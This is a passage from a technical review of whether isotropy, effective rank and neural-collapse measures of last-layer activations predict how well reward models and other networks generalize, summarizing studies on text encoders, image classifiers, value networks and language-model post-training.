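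Raising isotropy tended to reduce performance, and lowering it tended to help. With a negative λ, which lowers isotropy, the models' scores averaged over five random seeds were better than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, tied in one and worse in five. The differences were small, about 0.35 points on average on a 100-point scale, and ranged from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 1.2. Many were within the variation between seeds, and the modified loss had an advantage because it had extra settings to tune. The experiment is good evidence that these models did not need higher isotropy, but weaker evidence that lowering it helps.

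Rudman and Eickhoff also tried an older penalty that lowers average cosine similarity. It shifted the mean of the activations but left them almost completely anisotropic, with last-layer IsoScore* values of 0.004 to 0.007 after fine-tuning on sentiment. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty reduced ALBERT's accuracy from 71.3% to 66.0%. Earlier studies that used such penalties may therefore have tested the effect of moving the mean, not of isotropy.

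Theory about a classifier's weights, rather than its activations, also suggests that an even spectrum is not always best. In *From Geometry to Generalization*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) proved for a simplified classification problem that an optimizer that evens out the singular values of the weights reaches lower accuracy on new data than one that normalizes each class's weights separately. Evening out the spectrum turns the weights away from the true directions of the classes.

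### Evidence from text generators

Most reward models are built on decoders, the kind of transformer that generates text, so results from BERT may not carry over. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small decoders with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and varied the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. Isotropy stayed within a narrow range for models that performed well and models that performed badly, so it was of little use for telling them apart.

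Kulkarni and colleagues measured isotropy with the partition score, whose flaws might explain some of this. They applied it mainly to the matrix that turns hidden states into next-token predictions, which a reward model replaces with its reward head. They also checked the last-layer hidden states, which are more relevant to reward models. The geometry of these states changed little between training setups and did not explain the differences in performance. When they later fine-tuned the decoders on Python code, they examined effective rank but not isotropy.

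### What an isotropy score could say about a reward model

No study appears to have tested whether isotropy predicts how well a reward model generalizes. The closest is *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which takes 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses and averages each one's activations at five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It compares the cosine similarity of each pair of responses with the difference in their reward-model scores. This tests whether similar activations go with similar rewards, not whether anisotropic reward models make more errors.

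Average cosine similarity would be a poor choice for such a test, because adding the same large vector to every hidden state would push it toward 1 without changing the rankings. Preference training can create such a vector, at least in policies. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi et al., 2026) found that the training moved a policy's activations for preferred and rejected responses in the same direction by nearly the same amount.

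IsoScore avoids this problem, but like effective rank, it does not depend on which directions hold the variance. Suppose the hidden states of two reward models each vary mostly along one direction, and each model's reward head points along that direction. In the first model, the direction separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and in the second, it separates long answers from short ones. The two models could have the same IsoScore, though only the second would reward padding. A low score might even be a good sign, since a reward model that separates good responses from bad ones more widely will be less isotropic, like the two groups of texts above.

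IsoScore could still be useful for comparing checkpoints of one reward model on the same responses. A sharp drop would show that a few directions had come to account for most of the variance. The developer could then read the responses at the two extremes of the top direction to see whether they differ in quality or only in length or style. The participation ratio would show the same drop, because the two measures always move together when the width is fixed.

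## Does preference training itself cause neural collapse?

If ordinary preference training lowers the participation ratio in every reward model, good or bad, then a drop is a poor warning of failure. Preference training might do this because the Bradley-Terry loss is a kind of classification loss, and classifiers trained for long enough develop neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of each class shrink to a single point. Analysis of the Bradley-Terry loss suggests that it stretches the hidden states along one line, though ordinary reward-model training probably stops well short of full collapse.

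### Four properties of a collapsed classifier

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets and kept going after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. A classifier of this kind has one weight vector per class and picks the class whose vector gives the largest dot product with the activations, after adding a constant for each class. Four things happened together as training continued:

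1. The activations of each class shrank toward the class mean. The measure is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse and C is the number of classes. It falls toward 0.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C−1) between any two. This is the widest spread possible. The measures are the relative variation in length and the average gap between the cosines and −1/(C−1).
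3. Each class's weight vector came to point the same way as its class mean. The measure is the squared distance between the matrix of weights and the matrix of means, after scaling both to length 1.
4. The classifier came to pick the class with the nearest mean. The measure is the share of test images on which the two rules disagree.

When classes are equally common, the number of classes determines the shape of a fully collapsed network's spectrum. With ten classes, the features have equal variance in nine directions and none in the rest, so effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all equal 9. With two classes, all three equal 1.

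Test accuracy rose between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. The median gain across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three, including two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the largest dataset. The learning rate also dropped in steps during training, which may explain the gains.

### Networks that output numbers

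A reward model outputs a number, so regression is a closer comparison than classification. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) found that when a network predicts n numbers, its last-layer activations collapse into n dimensions. They scaled each activation vector to length 1 and measured its average squared distance from two subspaces, one spanned by the top n principal directions of the activations and the other by the n weight vectors of the output layer. Both distances fell toward zero on all six datasets. A third property concerns the angles between weight vectors, so it doesn't apply to a reward model with only one.

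Two of the datasets had a single output to predict. One had 600,000 camera images labeled with a simulated car's speed, and the other had about 25,000 photographs labeled with a person's age. In both, the activations shrank toward a line.

This happened only with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero, although a small amount was enough. To explain why, Andriopoulos and colleagues used a simplified model that ignores the network and lets each activation vector move freely. With one output and moderate penalties on the sizes of the weights and activations, the best solution puts every activation on the line through the weight vector, at a distance proportional to how far its target is from the average. Without penalties, the best solutions are

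H = W⁺Y + (I − W⁺W)Z

where the columns of H are the activations, W holds the output weights, Y holds the targets and Z is any matrix at all. The second term is the part of the activations at right angles to the weights. It doesn't affect the output, so the loss alone gives no reason to shrink it.

### What the Bradley-Terry loss asks for

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reduces it to training a classifier with a cross-entropy loss, the same loss that Papyan and colleagues used. But the two classes are the two possible orders of a pair, not "good response" and "bad response". The same response can win one comparison and lose another, so the results for image classifiers don't directly apply to reward models.

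Hong and colleagues worked out how the loss pulls on each hidden state. If h₊ belongs to the preferred response and h₋ to the rejected one, then

∂L/∂h₊ = −σ(−Δ)w

∂L/∂h₋ = +σ(−Δ)w

Gradient descent pushes h₊ along the reward head w and h₋ the same distance in the opposite direction. In the earlier toy example, w = (0.6, 0.8), the hidden states were (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), and Δ was 1. A step of size 1 moves them to (2.16, 1.22) and (0.84, 0.28), which raises Δ to 1.54. Their average stays at (1.5, 0.75), and their components perpendicular to w do not change.

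The gradients are Hong and colleagues' result, but the effects on the spectrum described here are a deduction, which assumes that the hidden states move freely and that w stays fixed. Under these assumptions, every pair moves the hidden states along w, whatever the text is about. Once most pairs are in the right order, variance along w keeps growing while variance in the other directions stays the same, so the effective rank on the training data eventually falls. The participation ratio falls much faster than the effective rank computed from singular values, as in the earlier example of one large value among a hundred.

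The effective rank may rise before it falls. Increasing the variance along one principal direction raises a measure whose current value is k while that direction's share of the total is below 1/k, and lowers it once the share exceeds 1/k. This holds for the participation ratio and for both versions of effective rank, if shares for the singular-value version are taken from the sum of singular values. In Wang's small language model, the effective rank from eigenvalues was 193, so the turning point would be about 0.5% of the variance. A new reward head points in a random direction, which probably holds less variance than that.

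A developer can also detect the stretch from the variance of the rewards, without computing a spectrum. This variance equals the variance of the hidden states along w multiplied by the squared length of w. Hong and colleagues found that the length of w stayed within about 2% of 1 in four models, each trained with four random seeds, so in these models the variance of the rewards almost equals the variance along w. If stretching along w were the only reason for a low effective rank, the variance of the rewards would give a developer the same information as the effective rank.

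Adding a penalty produces full collapse. Suppose the loss for each pair also includes (λ/2)(‖h₊‖² + ‖h₋‖²), much like the penalty in Andriopoulos and colleagues' simplified model. Setting the gradients to zero gives

h₊ = (σ(−Δ)/λ)w

h₋ = −(σ(−Δ)/λ)w

This is also a deduction. Components at right angles to w disappear, so the effective rank is 1. Subtracting the second line from the first and taking the dot product with w gives Δ = 2‖w‖²σ(−Δ)/λ. This equation has only one solution, so Δ is the same for every pair. If w has length 1 and λ is 0.1, every preferred response gets a reward of 1.06 and every rejected response gets −1.06. The reward model would then give a slightly better answer the same score as a much better one. When a response appears in several pairs, as in InstructGPT's rankings, it still ends up on the line along w, but its position depends on its wins and losses.

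### Shifts that the loss ignores

Centering removes a shift shared by all responses, but not shifts that vary by prompt. Adding the same vector b to both responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss either, because w·(h₊ + b) − w·(h₋ + b) = Δ. These prompt-specific shifts can raise or lower the effective rank without changing the order of any two responses to the same prompt. A developer could remove them by computing the spectrum from the differences h₊ − h₋.

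In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues measured a shared shift in policies trained to rank responses by their average log-probability per token. In four runs that ended with broken text generation, they added the learned shift to the original model. This lowered the scores of preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. A drop of one nat makes a token about 2.7 times less likely. A policy based on Llama-2-7B gave its highest score to the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, yet almost all of its outputs degenerated into one repeated token.

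A reward model doesn't generate text, so it can't break that way. But a shared shift cancels exactly in a reward model's loss and only approximately in a policy's. Li and colleagues also found such a shift after supervised fine-tuning with no ranking loss, so preference training isn't the only source.

### Where real reward models differ

Hidden states can't move freely, because the same network produces all of them. An update for one pair also moves the hidden states of other texts, and the network can separate a pair only by features it detects in the text. If length separates many training pairs, long responses the reward model has never seen will move along the head too. We can't predict from the free-activation argument which features the network will use, and those features largely determine how well it generalizes.

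The reward head also changes direction during training, though its length stays nearly constant. According to Hong and colleagues' derivation, each preference pair moves the head toward h₊ − h₋, so early and late updates push the hidden states along somewhat different lines.

Many language models also rescale their last-layer activations to a nearly fixed length. In Hong and colleagues' plots for two 3-billion-parameter reward models, hidden-state lengths differ by only a few percent within each model. A vector of fixed length can grow along w only by shrinking in other directions. This constraint could lower the effective rank faster than the free-activation argument predicts, or it could only shrink the average vector, which centering removes anyway.

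The biggest difference is probably the length of training. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 epochs, and Andriopoulos and colleagues trained for 200,000 to 1.5 million epochs on small robot datasets. Reward models usually train for only one epoch. They also learn from labels that people often disagree about, so they are unlikely to reach zero training error. They could still collapse partially, since *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs of collapse appear before training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually.

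Hong and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this. In both 3-billion-parameter reward models, the average distance between h₊ and h₋ grew steadily over a single epoch. This is consistent with the predicted stretch, but the distance includes differences in every direction, so its growth doesn't show that the hidden states approached a line.

### Whether collapse helps or hurts

Evidence from language models links collapse to better generalization. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained 230 small models on simple children's stories, treating each of 29,233 possible next tokens as a class. Models with lower validation loss had less variation within classes and agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. Larger models and longer training both increased collapse and lowered validation loss, so to remove these effects they also trained 21 models that differed only in the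 order of the data. Across these 21 models, agreement with the nearest-mean rule explained 49% of the variance in validation loss (p = 0.0001). Variation within classes explained only 19% (p = 0.0485), which is weak evidence given that they tested seven measures.

These results don't suggest that a low effective rank is good. The models had at most 1,024 dimensions for 29,233 classes, so their class means spread out over the whole space. The effective rank can stay high when representations collapse toward thousands of well-separated points, but it falls to 1 when they collapse toward two. Wu and Papyan also didn't study models after preference training.

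Results for image classifiers are less favorable. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse test performance, on familiar data and in transfer to new tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports a trade-off between transfer and the detection of unfamiliar images. Across the layers of one network, VGG17, collapse correlated positively with detection performance (0.77) and negatively with transfer performance (−0.60).

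They then built networks with an encoder designed to resist collapse, followed by a projector designed to collapse. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, VGG17's projector wrongly accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 88% for the encoder. On transfer to eight other datasets, the projector had an error of 66%, compared with 42% for the encoder. Layers differ in more than their degree of collapse, so comparing whole networks is a fairer test. The redesign reduced VGG17's transfer error from 50% to 42%, but barely reduced that of a small vision transformer.

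Transfer in these experiments meant training a new classifier on the old activations. A reward model uses the same head when it scores unfamiliar text, so activation components orthogonal to that head's weights don't affect its scores. Losing those components from the last layer can't cause ranking errors by itself, though it would matter if a developer later retrained the head.

The most relevant evidence against collapse comes from regression, where Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* that collapse consistently harms models. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an effective rank of 2. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest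 neighbor to its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the share of points with a ratio below μ should be about 1 − μ^(−d).

Models tended to do badly when their activations had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. On 20,000 examples of a simulated running robot, increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced the intrinsic dimension from 7.9 to 3.5, below the targets' 5.3, and raised the test error from 0.27 to 0.70.

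The result was more complicated on a second task, controlling a similar robot from images. The targets in this task had an intrinsic dimension of 6.1, and its scores range from 0 to 100.

| Weight decay | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension | Test error | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 9.8 | 3.35 | 28.9 |
| 0.00001 | 76.8 | 9.9 | 3.24 | 40.1 |
| 0.00005 | 77.3 | 10.0 | 3.09 | 30.8 |
| 0.0001 | 69.9 | 10.0 | 3.00 | 33.0 |
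| 0.0005 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.38 | 34.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.21 | 55.4 |
| 0.005 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.44 | 27.8 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.73 | 14.4 |

The best model had already collapsed by RankMe's measure, so "consistently" is too strong. RankMe also barely changed over the last four rows, while the task score ranged from 14.4 to 55.4. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because weight decay may affect performance in other ways.

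Their main experiments had between 2 and 25 target values, never one. A line can represent any single number, so a reward model whose hidden states shrink to a line can still grade responses finely. It would lose that ability if the hidden states shrank further, to the two points in the penalized solution, where the intrinsic dimension is 0. Effective rank and participation ratio can't distinguish the two cases, since both equal 1 for any set of points on a line. A histogram of the rewards would show the difference.

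## How well have rank measures predicted performance in other networks?

Rank measures have predicted performance fairly well among similar networks but badly across varied ones. Better networks had higher rank in some studies and lower rank in others. Large drops in rank have accompanied some complete failures, though those failures were usually also visible in the loss or the score. The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, game-playing agents and small language models, which resemble reward models to different degrees.

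### Image models trained without labels

The best-known positive result is for RankMe. Garrido and colleagues tested it on 110 image models they trained on ImageNet without labels, using five methods. Each network ended in a projector, a few extra layers that developers discard after training. The team computed RankMe on the projector's outputs and measured performance by training a linear classifier on the layer beneath the projector, for ImageNet and ten other datasets.

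Among models trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe generally had higher accuracy. Choosing training settings by RankMe gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing them with ImageNet's validation labels. But high rank was necessary, not sufficient. Some full-rank models did badly, and one method's best model on a dataset of car photographs did not have the highest rank. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) also counts low accuracy despite a reasonable effective rank as a separate failure, based on experiments with a small vision transformer.

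The test suited RankMe better than a test on reward models would. Garrido and colleagues varied settings that directly change the rank, which made rank likely to explain the differences in accuracy. They also trained a new classifier for each dataset, which could use extra directions in the representation that a reward model's existing head cannot.

### Fifty-two image classifiers and eight text encoders

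In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) compared 52 published ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. Yadav measured the participation ratio of the activations just before the classifier. With the models run on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, this ratio had a partial correlation of 0.75 with accuracy after controlling for model size, which is the paper's main result. On ImageNet images, the partial correlation was 0.67.

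| Networks | Models | Correlation with accuracy | Controlling for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers, CIFAR-10 images | 52 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet classifiers, ImageNet images | 52 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Text encoders fine-tuned on sentiment | 8 | −0.96 | −0.90 |

Yadav controlled only for the number of parameters. The most accurate families, such as ConvNeXt and Swin, are among the newest, while VGG and SqueezeNet, with accuracies between 58% and 74%, are among the oldest. Training methods improved between the older and newer families, which could have raised both accuracy and the participation ratio. Models in one family also share a design, so the 52 models provide fewer than 52 independent comparisons.

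The correlation reverses for the text encoders. The most accurate, ELECTRA-base, scored 95.3% with a participation ratio of 1.27, and the least accurate, BERT-tiny, scored 83.5% with a ratio of 4.43. Neural collapse would produce this pattern, because it pushes the participation ratio toward 1 when there are two classes. The correlation was also negative on a three-class task, though that comparison included only four models.

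Yadav argues that the relation is causal, because adding noise to activations changes both quantities. Noise raised the participation ratio of ResNet18, an image classifier, from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. This shows that noise affects both, but not that one determines the other. The relation was also negative here, whereas it was positive across the 52 classifiers. When Yadav kept only the top 16 of the same network's 512 principal directions, its accuracy hardly changed, so the classifier did not need most of the directions.

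When Yadav trained 11 image classifiers from scratch for 50 epochs, the participation ratio became a significant predictor of final accuracy before accuracy itself did, at around epoch 20. Across these models, higher participation ratios went with higher accuracy. But this relation may not hold even between two training runs of one architecture. The ResNet18 in this group reached 94.4% accuracy with a participation ratio of 4.1, while the one in the noise experiment reached 86.8% with a ratio of 9.8.

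Yadav also measured participation ratios in 15 text-generating language models, the kind of network that most reward models start from, but did not compare these ratios with accuracy. Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between the last-layer value and the logarithm of its ratio to the first-layer value. Both quantities depend on the last-layer value, so some correlation is built in.

### Value networks

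A value network estimates the total future reward that an agent, such as a game-playing program, can expect from its current situation. Like a reward model, it outputs the dot product of its last hidden layer and a weight vector. It usually learns by bootstrapping, which means it is trained to predict the reward just received plus its own earlier estimate of the reward still to come.

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) found that bootstrapped value networks lose rank as they train, and typically perform worse as they do. It measured rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum. On Atari video games, often only 20 to 100 of 512 directions remained active. More updates on the same data made both rank and performance fall sooner. In a small grid world where the correct values can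 be computed, the features gradually lost the ability to represent those values, even with newly fitted output weights.

In the same study, a penalty on the singular values limited the rank loss and improved Atari agents trained on a fixed log of past play. This is stronger evidence that rank loss hurts performance than seeing the two fall together, although the penalty may have helped in other ways.

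Kumar and colleagues, however, identified a cause that is absent from reward models, which is training on the network's own estimates. When they instead trained value networks on the total rewards that agents had actually received, the rank did not collapse. A reward model's labels, like those rewards, are fixed before training. Kumar and colleagues also note that a fall in rank is usually beneficial in supervised learning, which includes reward-model training.

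### Widening the comparison

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested the link between rank and performance more broadly, using the same rank measure on agents trained on logged play. In a narrow sweep with one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank scored higher on Atari games. When the team added other models and a wider range of settings, the relation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed ranks matched the best scores from the narrow sweep, and some with high ranks played badly.

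In a comparison of 256 configurations on two games, Asterix and Gravitar, the score gap between high-rank and low-rank networks varied with the activation function. Some networks used ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, and others used tanh, a smooth curve. On Gravitar, ReLU networks above the median rank scored 1.15 higher on a normalized scale than those below it, while the gap among tanh networks was only 0.19. On Asterix, the gaps were 0.089 for ReLU and 0.009 for tanh.

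A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every input, and a dead unit adds nothing to the rank. High learning rates kill units, which both lowers the rank and makes the agents play worse. Tanh networks did not collapse in a similar way, but switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 without reliably improving the agents. Most reward models probably don't lose rank this way, because the hidden state in a transformer is a running sum over layers rather than the direct output of ReLU units.

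The timing of a measurement matters too, because a single low reading could come from either the start of training or a later failure. In the first few updates, the rank of a ReLU value network often fell sharply, sometimes to a single digit, without harming the agent. It then rose as the agent learned more complex play, and in some runs fell again as play deteriorated.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tried using rank to choose an agent, as a developer might use it to choose a reward model. They trained ReLU networks with 12 learning rates, picked the one with the highest rank, and measured regret, which is how far the chosen agent fell short of the best one available. After 2 million updates, average regret was 0.24 when they chose by rank and 0.45 when they chose the network with the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, it was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units. The standard errors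 were around 0.1, but the reversal suggests that a developer would need to know which measure works better at each stage of training.

In their closest test of distribution shift, the agents with lower rank were more robust. Agents trained by Q-learning, a bootstrapped method, had much lower ranks than agents trained to imitate the logged actions, but they kept more of their normal score on six games when the team shifted or rescaled the images at test time. With shifted images, the Q-learning agents averaged 2.04 on a robustness measure that adds up the share of the score kept at each level of distortion, and the imitators averaged 1.26. The two groups also had different training objectives, so low rank may not be what made the Q-learning agents robust, but robustness did not require a higher rank.

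### A different "effective dimension"

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared five agents on 60 Atari games and found that better agents tended to have a lower effective dimension. This looks like a contradiction of Kumar and colleagues, but the measure is different. Suppose a matrix has one row of features for each of S game states. P is the projection onto the space spanned by its columns, and eᵢ is a vector with 1 for state i and 0 for every other state. Then

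effective dimension = S · maxᵢ ‖P eᵢ‖²

The effective dimension lies between the ordinary rank and S. It is low when learning the value of one state helps the network estimate the values of many others. A single feature has an effective dimension of 1 if it equals 1 in every state, but S if it equals 1 in one state and 0 in all others. Both feature matrices have exactly one nonzero singular value, so their effective rank is 1, even though the second feature is useless for generalizing.

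Features can have low effective dimension and high rank at the same time. Le Lan and colleagues added a penalty on long feature vectors to an agent learning from 5% of the logged data on 17 games. Its returns rose on all 17. The penalty lowered the effective dimension for the first 80 rounds of training but also prevented a substantial loss of rank, so, as they acknowledge, it is hard to tell which change helped.

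### Networks that choose actions

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that developers also use to train language models against reward models. With five random seeds per setting, the rank of the policy network, which chooses actions, declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight simulated-robot settings (four robots, each with two activation functions). Performance collapsed in three of the six games and for three of the four robots, so in at least two games the rank declined without a collapse in performance.

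In the worst cases on Atari, every unit in the policy network's last hidden layer died, and the network gave the same action probabilities in every state. Penalizing changes in those units' inputs reduced the collapse, so the link between internal changes and failure is not a coincidence.

The value network is more like a reward model than the policy network is, but its rank was a poor warning of declining performance. In most environments, its rank fell substantially only after the policy's performance had declined and rewards had become scarcer. In Gravitar, however, where rewards are always scarce, the value network's rank collapsed before the policy network's.

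*One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu et al., 2025) reports a similar failure in a single network trained to plan in eight Atari games at once. Its performance stayed stable on simple games such as Pong, but on Seaquest it improved and then collapsed. The effective rank of its features fell, many more units became nearly inactive, and its internal state vectors grew much larger in magnitude. These changes happened together, so the case doesn't show that rank adds information beyond the other two measures.

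### Language models collapsed on purpose

Hofmann and Mäder provide the clearest case of harm in *Force without transmission* (2026). They trained small language models with 9 to 11 million parameters and then weakened the skip connections, which carry each token's activations from one layer to the next. Attention repeatedly averaged the tokens' activations until they pointed in nearly the same direction. The stable rank of the last layer fell from about 8 to below 1.5.

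The collapsed models' loss was 1.73 to 1.94 nats higher than that of healthy models trained on the same data, so on average they assigned the correct next token roughly a sixth of the probability that the healthy models did. They did little better than a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. None of the 18 collapsed networks recovered in 4,000 further training steps without intervention.

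Hofmann and Mäder produced this result only by making an extreme change, cutting the skip connections to 2% of their normal strength. At 3%, all the 12-layer networks kept their rank. A developer would also have noticed the failure from the loss alone.

Rank gave both false alarms and false reassurance. In 24 of 26 healthy runs, it dipped below 1.5 during the first 160 steps and then recovered. Restoring the skip connections later brought back the rank of most collapsed networks, but their loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 nats above the healthy level, perhaps partly because they had lost training time. In another test, Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. All eight networks lost rank and regained it without intervention, so a rank check at the end would have passed them, but their final loss was 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than that of copies trained normally.

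### Why the sign changes

This is partly because tasks need different numbers of directions. A two-class sentiment classifier needs only one, while a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier can use up to 999. A bootstrapped value network also needs spare directions because its targets keep changing. Extra directions help a network that has too few, but may hold only noise in one that already has enough.

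The sign of the correlation between rank and performance also depends on why the networks in a study differ. Dead units lower rank and harm performance, added noise raises rank and harms performance, and separating two classes more cleanly lowers rank and improves performance. The correlation reflects whichever of these varied most, which is probably why the relation that Gulcehre and colleagues found did not hold in a broader set of networks.

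A reward model outputs one number and learns from fixed labels, so it is more like the sentiment classifiers than a bootstrapped value network. If rank correlates with a reward model's accuracy on familiar responses, the correlation could well be negative. There is less reason to expect either a positive or a negative correlation on unfamiliar responses, because a reward model that scores by length can also have a low rank.

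## How does fine-tuning change the spectrum of a language model's activations?

Fine-tuning can raise or lower a language model's effective rank, depending on the kind of training. In the most complete study so far, supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised it, and reinforcement learning lowered it. All the language models in this section are policies, not reward models, but the results are still relevant because a reward model starts as a language model that has gone through at least some of the same training.

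### Three phases of pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li and colleagues followed saved checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint, took the last-layer activations at the final token, and computed effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

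1. It dropped quickly while the learning rate was ramping up.
2. It then grew two- to threefold.
3. It fell again as the variance gathered in the top directions.

The phases coincided with changes in the Pythia models' abilities. Li and colleagues compared each model's answer probabilities with those of a lookup model, which predicts the next token from the longest matching stretch of text in the training data. Agreement peaked late in the second phase, which suggests that the models were memorizing short word sequences. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in the third phase, as the rank fell.

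Effective rank also correlated negatively with accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, across the checkpoints of each of six models, with correlations from −0.62 to −0.89. But a model's checkpoints differ mainly in how long it has trained, so this doesn't show that lowering the rank raises accuracy.

OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on SciQ depended on the lower-variance directions of its activations. When Li and colleagues kept only the 10 directions with the most variance, accuracy fell from 97% to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they removed those 10 and kept the rest, accuracy was 96.6%.

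The three phases also appeared in a simplified linear model, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to predict. When either condition was missing, the rank rose and leveled off. A reward model predicts one number, so it doesn't meet the second condition, and this theory gives no reason to expect the three phases in reward-model training.

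### What each kind of post-training did

The evidence on post-training is narrower because the ranks come from one line of models, Tülu 3.1, which starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and goes through three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to math problems. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so the order may have affected the results.

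| Training | Effective rank | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Rose | Better | Worse | Not tested |
| DPO | Rose | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| RLVR | Fell | Better with 16 attempts | Not tested | Worse with 256 attempts |

The results for supervised fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar data come from a different model, OLMo-2-1B. Li and colleagues took base checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned each on the preferred responses in an Anthropic preference dataset. Longer pretraining lowered the loss on held-out examples from that dataset but raised it on AlpacaFarm, another chat dataset. When an AI judge compared the models fine-tuned on Anthropic's data with ones fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, the first group's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on and the base model's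 rank rose. This is only weak evidence that the rise in rank during fine-tuning harms robustness, because the experiment varied the amount of pretraining. Li and colleagues extend the claim to DPO in their abstract, but they did not test that extension.

For RLVR, the measure of diversity is how many problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. After 2,400 training steps, the model did better than its post-DPO starting point on AMC-23, a math competition, with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 attempts and a 92% chance within 256, so a large k also counts problems the model rarely solves. RLVR probably made common solutions more frequent and some rare ones rarer. The rank fell over the same period, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mostly correlational.

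DPO is the stage most like reward-model training. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the reward defined as

β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π is the policy's probability of response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model's probability, and β is a constant. Li and colleagues explain the rise in rank by comparing DPO to contrastive training of image models, which also separates positive from negative examples and increases the complexity of the features. That explanation would apply equally to a reward model. But the earlier argument about freely moving hidden states predicts that a reward model's rank on its training data eventually falls.

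The two predictions could both be right. DPO's reward depends on the probability of every token in the response, so training can widen the gap between two responses along many directions, whereas a reward head allows only one. Li and colleagues also measured rank on web text rather than preference pairs. The Tülu result therefore doesn't establish that a healthy reward model's rank will rise.

Effective rank also misses changes that leave the number of directions the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, identified small sets of directions linked to repetition and to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' stated beliefs. Supervised fine-tuning moved these directions substantially, while reward-based training mostly left them in place and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026),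 supervised fine-tuning likewise created many features that the original model lacked and suppressed others, but reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes.

### Compression without lost information

In 2020, before these measurements, Aghajanyan and colleagues used the term "representational collapse" for the degradation of a pretrained model's general-purpose representations during fine-tuning. Effective rank can fall without this degradation.

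Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that effective rank can fall without any change in rewards. Suppose a reward model's hidden states have two coordinates with equal variance. Dividing the second coordinate by 100 and multiplying the reward head's weight on it by 100 leaves every reward unchanged, but the effective rank computed from eigenvalues falls from 2 to about 1.001. Normalization layers in real networks restrict such rescaling.

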